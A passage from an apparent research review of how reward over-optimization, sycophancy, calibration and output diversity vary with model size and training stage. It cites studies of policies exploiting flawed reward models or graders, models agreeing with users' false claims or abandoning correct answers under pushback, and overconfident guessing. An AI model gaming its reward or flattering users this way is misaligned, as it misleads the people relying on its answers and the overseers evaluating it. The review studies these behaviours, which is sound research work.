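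In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implied reward model, so using a larger Pythia model improves both. The result of Rafailov and colleagues is therefore closer to the finding that larger reward models resist exploitation than to the test of larger policies. On that reading, the two papers agree. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, used rewards that did not improve as the agent got larger.

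The effect of size also depends on how much skill it takes to exploit the flaw. Holding a car on the ramp at the right moment takes skill that the smallest networks lacked. The bad answers that Gao and colleagues' proxies overrated took no such skill, since a policy of 1.2 billion parameters produced the sentence about tornadoes without any training against the proxy. If both policies could already write such answers, there is little reason to expect the larger one to exploit the proxy more.

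The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant. Gao and colleagues started from competent language models and compared them at equal KL divergence. Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training, so their result includes any tendency of larger networks to make more progress in the same time. An abrupt change of strategy is also much easier to detect across the thousandfold range of sizes in Pan and colleagues' study than between Gao and colleagues' two policies, which differ in size by a factor of five.

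My reading would be wrong if larger language models trained against a fixed, flawed grader exploited it much more than smaller ones do.

### Newer and larger experiments

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran something close to that test on medical questions, with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, rather than a reward model, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the policy earned reward for every criterion it marked as met. Three much stronger models rechecked the answers. At regular points in training, the team measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that all three stronger models rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes.

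The quality of the grader mattered far more. When a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't climb. This matches, at larger model sizes, the pattern Gao and colleagues found, although training on lists of criteria is related to preference training rather than the same thing.

Hou and colleagues tested policies of up to about 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the largest. Larger policies again benefited less, but the study had no gold reward, so it can't show whether they exploited the reward model more.

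The recent study most similar to the original design had less conclusive results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using a version of DPO that keeps collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. In the tests of policy size, the proxy judges had 4 billion parameters. One kind of proxy judge gave only a verdict, and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

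With the reasoning judge, larger policies began to over-optimize earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's around step 320, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With the verdict-only judge, however, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings.

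The earlier peaks don't quite contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies by KL divergence rather than by training step. A larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues lack KL records good enough to check this, and each of their curves comes from a single run.

Their study also shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of gold judge. The gold judge usually gave higher ratings to policies trained with verdict-only judges, but it was itself verdict-only and came from the same model family. When a different and larger model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, the policies trained with verdict-only judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. High gold ratings could also hide other side effects. In one pairing, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating was at its peak, a repetition that a judge comparing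 two stories at a time is unlikely to detect.

Outside text-only settings, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reward hacking becomes less common as models grow to 32 billion parameters. The largest model still had a hacking rate of 11.9%, even with an improved reward.

Most work with a gold judge still uses much smaller models than this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a policy with 6.9 billion parameters as a larger one, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which relates the useful KL budget to the number of comparisons, uses a single policy with 4 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer among the strongest open models, is about 50 times the size of the largest policy Raychev and colleagues trained and 13 times the size of Mahmoud and colleagues' largest. The leading companies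 seldom publish their models' sizes, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far those models are beyond the tested range.

Extrapolating this far is risky. The laws relating a language model's general performance to its size have held over six orders of magnitude, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that they may break down beyond the observed range. The evidence on policy size and over-optimization covers barely more than one order of magnitude in any single experiment with a gold judge. These experiments are also hard to extend to frontier models, because they work best when the gold judge is clearly more capable than the policy, and no such judge exists for the strongest models.

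## Sycophancy within single model families

A gold judge that rewards agreement, as people do, can't detect sycophancy. Researchers therefore measure it directly by telling a model what the user believes and checking whether the answer changes. The claim that sycophancy grows with model size comes from one such test, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022).

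"Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt began with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a question. In one example, a language researcher named Alice says her field has made remarkable progress, and the model is asked whether it agrees or disagrees that most recent work in the field is on the wrong track. Other question sets covered politics and philosophy. The study measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer that matched the user's view. A model that ignored the biography would match about half the time.

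Larger models matched the user's views much more often. The 52-billion-parameter models did so on more than 90% of the questions about language research and philosophy. Perez and colleagues also varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this made little difference at any model size. Models with none were about as sycophantic as the rest. The team suggested that base models learn sycophancy from web text, since people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their views.

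### Were the zero-step models really base models?

The zero-step result puzzled the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares Alice's opinions, so a base model's predictions should be far less one-sided. In 2023 nostalgebraist gave the questions about language research to OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy at any size. The largest GPT-3 base model matched the user 53.7% of the time, and davinci-002, a newer base model, did so 53.5% of the time. An OpenAI researcher then ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%.

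Among the OpenAI models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both of which had further training, were clearly sycophantic. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and model answers that people had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-001, an earlier model also trained by imitation, was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, so the training data probably mattered as well as the method.

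Several people tried to explain the conflict with Anthropic's results. The two analyses used different statistics, but using Perez and colleagues' statistic barely changed the OpenAI figures. Adding "I believe the best answer is" to the prompt, as Anthropic had done, changed them by a few points at most and did not always raise them. Another suggestion was that Anthropic's zero-step models had already been trained to imitate conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, as Anthropic had done in earlier work. Perez replied that the models had had no such training. If so, they were true base models and the discrepancy remains unexplained. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) still list it as a disagreement in the field.

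If Anthropic's result is typical, preference training can't be the main cause of this kind of agreement. OpenAI's models suggest instead that later training is the cause, though not necessarily reinforcement learning. Newer base models fall in between. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the same three question sets on open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which matched the user 71–72% of the time. A base model can therefore start well above chance. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, when web text already contained many chatbot conversations, so they can't show which of the 2022 results was typical of its time.

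### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Results from Google models of different sizes support Perez and colleagues' finding about model size. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the same question sets to PaLM, a base model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and to Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is supervised training on many tasks phrased as instructions, with no preference comparisons.

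PaLM matched the user's opinion 19.8 percentage points more often at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and another 10.0 points more often at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which uses no preference data, increased sycophancy at every size. It added 26.0 points for the smallest model, about as much as the 67-fold increase in size from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may rise with model size because larger models are better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. A small model that can't connect Alice's biography to "disagree" will score about 50%, however strong its tendency to agree with users. If better reading comprehension explains part of the rise, the trend should level off once models can identify the matching option from every biography.

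Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a further test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and endorsed the sum, models of every size tended to agree. This is a problem for the argument that knowledge protects larger models from sycophancy, because the larger models had rejected the same sums when no user opinion was given.

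Sycophancy was easy to reduce in most of the models. Wei and colleagues turned ordinary labeled datasets into true and false claims, attached a random user opinion to each, and trained the models to answer according to the facts. They left out claims that a model couldn't already classify correctly, since training on those would teach it to guess. Agreement with users on opinion questions fell by 4.7 to 10.0 points, and the larger models rejected the false sums almost perfectly even when the user endorsed them. But the 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it could never distinguish true claims from false ones. A trend with size among untreated models can therefore disappear after a modest change to the training data, although the change may not work on the smallest models. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in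 ChatGPT or Google's Bard, possibly because of their additional training data or hidden instructions.

### Do people reward sycophancy?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people preferred sycophantic answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and a regression used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen. The regression was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

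The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception than to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. But the crowd workers were judging other people's misconceptions, and people who hold the misconception themselves might like the agreeing answer more.

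Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers agreed less with users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on work that users said they liked or disliked. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. These results fit the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived, in which training increases agreement only where agreeing answers tend to earn the highest rewards. Sharma and colleagues used a single reward model, so their results can't show a trend with size.

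*From Preference Data to Personalization* reanalyzed Anthropic's data and two other preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found may therefore have come from cases where the user was right. Preference data can still push a model toward flattery on some topics, though not uniformly.

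### Which training stage adds it?

Some developers of open models now publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training, so outsiders can measure the effect of each stage. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy this way in three model families, using SycEval (factual rebuttals), the Perez questions (opinions) and ELEPHANT (personal advice). The figures are percentages of sycophantic answers.

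| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
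| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, the average change was close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on the opinion and advice tests. In OLMo 3, the largest late increase on the Perez questions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

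However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in the same OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during its preference stage. For half of the preference pairs in that stage, the developers marked an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than one from a model with 0.6 billion, without anyone judging the answers. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that GPT had judged. Apparently a model can become more sycophantic by learning whatever distinguishes a large model's answers from a small one's, even if nobody chose answers for being flattering.

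Different tests can give such different results because "sycophancy" covers behaviors with different origins. Yao and colleagues separated two of them in 13 checkpoints from five model lines, mostly using multiple-choice questions. They measured, in log-odds, how strongly a model favors its own answer over the one the user suggests (the lead) and how far the suggestion shifts that preference (the push). If a model's lead for the right answer is 2 and the remark "I think the answer is B" produces a push of 3 toward B, the model switches to B. If later training raises the lead to 5, the same push no longer changes the answer.

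Later training raised the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, although accuracy usually changed by only a few points. A tuned model may therefore switch answers less often than its base model just because its lead is larger, which makes its wrong answers as hard to change as its right ones. The base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, and later training mostly preserved that order. So deference to a claim in the prompt, the behavior closest to what Perez and colleagues tested, starts in pretraining.

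The tendency to give in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and some abandoned many that they held firmly. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

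The base models' high SycEval scores in the table seem to conflict with this, but SycEval's rebuttals become steadily stronger and include arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues also tested replies that named a different answer. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which Tülu 3 was built, switched about half the time in response to these, which is close to its 59% on SycEval.

Preference training may change which questions a model gives in on, even if it leaves the overall rate of giving in unchanged. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared the individual questions on which models gave in, across 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. The base model predicted little of the released model's pattern, the model after supervised fine-tuning predicted part of it, and the model after DPO predicted most of it. Later checkpoints would resemble the final model more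 closely in any case, but models trained differently from the same base were much poorer predictors.

Most of these comparisons use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on Llama 3.1 70B and on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion. A user's claim pushed the models by a similar amount at every size, and later training raised the lead by a similar factor. So for claims placed in the prompt, they found neither the growth Perez and colleagues reported nor a clear decline.

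### When base and tuned models move apart

An older experiment seemed to show that sycophancy falls as base models get larger but rises as tuned models do. In *SHARP*, Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen1.5 models to play Hermione from Harry Potter and had other characters make claims to her, some absurd, such as that snow is always black. They counted how often the model failed to reject a false claim.

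| Model | 4 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English claims | 13.7% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Base, Chinese claims | 14.6% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Role-play training, all parameters | 27.4% | 31.0% | 49.1% |
| Role-play training, small added set of parameters (LoRA) | 37.1% | 14.2% | 37.0% |

The results are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Sycophancy falls steadily with size only in the base models' Chinese results, and it rises steadily only when all the parameters are trained. With LoRA, a cheaper training method, the largest model was no more sycophantic than the smallest. Kong and colleagues call the tuned models "aligned", but the tuning was supervised imitation of a character who has reasons to agree with her friends. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can reverse a trend with size, but it isn't evidence about preference training.

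In a family of models that read images, one failure also grew with size while another shrank. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced the picture in 1,000 visual questions with a black rectangle. They called it visual sycophancy when a model's internal probabilities showed that it had registered the missing picture and that the picture mattered, but it still invented an answer. They called it a language shortcut when the picture made little difference to the model's output. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, visual sycophancy in Qwen2.5-VL rose from 25.5% to 40.1% of questions, while language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

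Earlier versions of the paper gave a much steeper rise in visual sycophancy, from 72.4% to 95.3%, and Canale repeats those figures. Hong and Quan corrected them after finding that their test had counted many explicit refusals as sycophancy.

Even with the corrected rise, the share of black images for which Qwen2.5-VL invented any answer fell slightly, from 45.8% in the smaller model to 40.4% in the larger one. However, more of the larger model's invented answers came despite signs that it had detected the missing picture. Llama 3.2-Vision got worse on both measures, with invented answers rising from 45.8% at 11 billion parameters to 76.4% at 90 billion. In both families the largest model ran in a compressed form, which may have affected the comparison. The test also involves no user opinion, so it measures failure to admit ignorance more than flattery.

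Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. One of its two measures of sycophancy was 20.4% at 3 billion parameters, 0.1% at 7 billion, 50.5% at 32 billion and 43.7% at 72 billion. Comparing only the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models would show a very large rise, most of it due to the unusually low result at 7 billion.

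The broadest recent evidence on text models comes from *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), which tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Its main comparisons are between base and tuned versions of the same size, or between small and large models of the same family. Each question offered a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The researchers kept only facts that the model knew, then added pressure toward the wrong answer. Averaged over all models, 17% of answers changed when the user was very unsure of the wrong answer, 47% when the user was very sure of it, and 55% when an expert endorsed it.

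Size explained more of the difference between models than anything else, and it also changed the effect of tuning. Under factual pressure, tuning could make small models easier to sway than their base versions, but it usually made large models harder to sway.

To find out why, the team used Yao and colleagues' division into lead and push. Larger base models favored the truth more strongly, but pressure also moved them slightly more. In tuned models, the lead grew faster with size, and pressure moved the larger ones less. This supports the argument that knowledge protects larger models, at least after tuning. The findings may also help explain the older results. Opinion questions have no known fact to counter the pressure, so a larger base model's greater sensitivity to the user would show up directly as more agreement. The false sums that Flan-PaLM accepted came with a professor's endorsement,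 and expert endorsement was the most effective pressure in this study.

De Marez and colleagues compare base models with finished ones, so their result combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and whatever else each developer did. Yang and colleagues isolate the preference stage but test each family at only one size. To measure how the sycophancy added by preference training changes with size, researchers need checkpoints from every stage at several sizes. Tülu 3, which has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, would be a good candidate.

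## Calibration before and after preference training

Yao and colleagues found that later training makes a model favor its own answers much more strongly without making it much more accurate, so a model whose probabilities matched its accuracy beforehand will be overconfident afterward. Within a model family, larger models usually end up with smaller calibration errors. This seems to be mainly because they are right more often, not because training distorts their confidence less.

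### Calibration error and three kinds of confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its confidence averages 95% and it gets 48 right (80%), a gap of 15 points. On the other 40, its confidence averages 60% and it gets 22 right (55%), a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. Conversely, a badly calibrated model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. The usual measure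 of this separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for pure guessing.

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability of its answer token (such as the letter B), by the confidence it states in words, or by whether it answers at all. Asked for an obscure date, a model might answer rather than say it doesn't know, and say it is 90% sure while assigning its answer a probability of 40%. People who compare answers see only the text, so their preferences directly affect stated confidence and whether the model answers, but affect token probabilities only indirectly.

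### Early tests

The best-known early result comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a large collection of multiple-choice tasks. Token probabilities became better calibrated as the models grew, and also when the prompt included solved examples. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made even the largest model less accurate and worse calibrated.

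In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested RLHF models. These looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. Because the same temperature worked on all three, the result suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. They report no size trend for the RLHF models, so their finding that calibration improves with size applies only to base models.

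OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. The comparison covers only one model and doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

Even after post-training worsened its calibration, GPT-4 was far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when the models gave their answers a probability of about 96%, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%. Miscalibration can therefore fall from one model to the next even though post-training adds some to each.

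After preference training, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked preference-trained assistants for a percentage along with each answer. They compared it with how often the assistant repeated that answer over ten samples, which served as an estimate of the answer's probability. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 with sampling and 0.068 with stated percentages, while GPT-4's was 0.078 and 0.024. Asking for several guesses often reduced the error further. On science questions, ChatGPT's error was 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four. However, Claude 1's stated percentages on the science questions were less well calibrated than its sampled probabilities.

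These are two measurements of the same finished models, so they don't show that RLHF improved stated confidence. Tian and colleagues made only one before-and-after comparison, using the token probabilities of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and RLHF generally made those probabilities less well calibrated.

### Base and tuned models at two sizes

The most useful recent data on size come from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested base and finished versions of six open models on MMLU. The table gives the calibration error of token probabilities in percentage points, with differences calculated before rounding. The last column gives the share of questions a model gets wrong, which is the calibration error it would have if it were certain of every answer.

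| Model | Base | Finished (level) | Added effect | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 19.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 36.0 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

In all three families, the larger model had both the lower level and the smaller added effect, which was about half of the smaller model's in Llama and Qwen and about two-fifths in Gemma. But the last column falls with size too. Both finished Gemma models had about as much error as a model that was always certain. The Llama models had just over half of that maximum at either size, and the Qwen models 89% and 82% of it. Training apparently pushed the larger models toward certainty nearly as hard, and did less harm because more of their answers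 were right. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but errors as large as Gemma's are possible only if the figures cover the chosen answer alone.)

Stated confidence showed no such improvement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model how likely each of the four options was to be correct, one at a time. Only one option in four is right, so a model that said 90% every time would have an error of 65 points, and most of the finished models had errors near that. Training raised the error by 17 points in the smaller Llama model and 24 in the larger, and by 20 and 27 points in the two Qwen models. Gemma was the only family in which the error rose less in the larger model, by 16 points compared with 26 in the smaller. This test is harsher than that of Tian and colleagues, who asked only about answers the model had chosen itself.

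Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. The finished models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer came from the user. The gap averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average.

Other work supports the accuracy explanation. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every model size tested, and that calibration improved only because accuracy rose toward that level. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models with roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped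 those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Among overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond the limit that accuracy places on it.

Their base models were well calibrated at every size when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, but small models may have trouble with that format.

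When models from different families are compared, the more capable ones may be no better calibrated. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models and found no significant correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Differences in how developers train their models may well outweigh the benefit of size.

### Which stage does the damage?

Most of these comparisons are between the base model and the finished one. For one model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues also had a supervised checkpoint from just before preference training. The base model and this checkpoint were both fairly well calibrated, but the version after preference training with DPO was much worse.

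They also offer an explanation. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so pretraining should already have lowered it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, so it also favors accurate probabilities. The reward in preference training does not, because an answer earns the same score whatever probability the model assigned to it.

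*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested this more directly by training the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical data with different methods. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The preferred answers for DPO were the ones used for supervised training, and the rejected answers were random wrong options or, for some tasks, blank text. Raters' preference for confident prose could not have affected these pairs, so DPO can evidently produce overconfidence without any human bias in the data.

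Supervised training can also harm calibration. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions at each stage of training. They classed an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. About 4% of confident answers were wrong in the base model, 8% after supervised fine-tuning, 12% after DPO and 13% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The number of confident answers also grew about fourfold, so confident errors rose from 0.3% of all questions to 3.8%. Preference training (DPO) contributed more to that rise than any other stage, but less than half of it.

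Huang and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger one made a somewhat larger number of confident errors after training. This result deserves little weight because two tables in the paper give different counts for the same 8-billion-parameter model (1,768 and 924), and one shows its accuracy rising after training while the other shows it falling.

Sycophancy could also cause overconfidence if learning to agree with false claims makes a model worse at judging what is true. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. After this training, the model's calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions was 10.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the original model and 9.9 for one fine-tuned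 on correct trivia answers.

The difference was well within chance, so the "collapse" in the title did not occur. The training may have been too weak, since the model often rejected the planted answers beforehand. A model could also learn to give in to users but stay well calibrated when they aren't pressuring it. The experiment used one model size and an artificial reward, so it provides little evidence about ordinary preference training or larger models.

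### Why guessing pays

A model can be well calibrated and still answer questions it should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests encourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so it scores better than declining to answer. Developers who train for high scores on such tests will get models that always guess.

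Penalizing errors changes when a model should guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, a model gains by answering only when its probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when an error loses one point and 67% when it loses two. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place on all the other benchmarks.

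This incentive doesn't depend on human preferences, and it applies equally to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Human preferences have a separate effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models learn from annotators who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models were biased toward confident answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

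The bias may be more against hedging than in favor of expressing certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a public reward model gave average scores of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to statements with added expressions of certainty, and −1.9 to hedged statements. A policy trained on those scores would learn to drop its hedges, even if its token probabilities remained accurate.

The two causes call for different remedies, and the cause that Kalai and colleagues describe looks easier to correct in larger models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to training with automatic checks. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes sense if larger models are better at telling what they know. When Kadavath and colleagues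 trained base models to predict whether they could answer a trivia question, the larger ones generally applied this skill better to arithmetic, programming and other unfamiliar tasks.

### Can the lost calibration be recovered?

If preference training only exaggerates a model's confidence scores, developers can correct them by rescaling, but rescaling won't help if training erases the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. Separation, which measures that difference, is the better way to tell whether the damage can be corrected, because changing the temperature leaves the order of the scores nearly intact.

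Larger chat models do well on this measure. Plaut and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 57% to 69% between Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and from 71% to 82% between Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion. AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy across all 14 models. They needed only 20 labeled questions to set a confidence threshold for abstaining, which substantially improved scores when wrong answers were penalized. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. But they didn't test the base versions, so some of the information could have been lost.

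Huang and colleagues report a much worse result. The consistency of repeated responses separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 78% in base models but only 51% in tuned ones. The paper doesn't make clear which questions these figures cover. It describes repeated sampling only for confident errors, where consistency is likely to be least informative.

Simple rescaling often leaves much of the calibration error in place. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the best single temperature for each dataset still left about 70% of the error in ChatGPT's sampled probabilities. A correction fitted to one task may also fail on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports that the ideal temperature for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's stated confidence was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions.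 In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by predicting a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods without losing the benefits of RLHF.

None of this fixes the wording that users read. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models still preferred expressions of certainty to hedges even with the temperature set to its maximum.

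## Output diversity and answer length as models grow

Preference training can make a model's answers to open questions more alike, through the same sharpening of output probabilities that makes it overconfident. Within a model family, larger fully trained assistants usually give more repetitive answers. There is much weaker evidence that preference training itself removes more variety from larger models, and larger models often give more varied answers when only good ones are counted. There is little evidence on how preference training's effect on answer length changes with model size.

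### Supervised training and RLHF compared

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test of how much variety RLHF removes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The first measure of diversity counted distinct words and short phrases. The second was one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of summaries. The third used a model to detect whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another.

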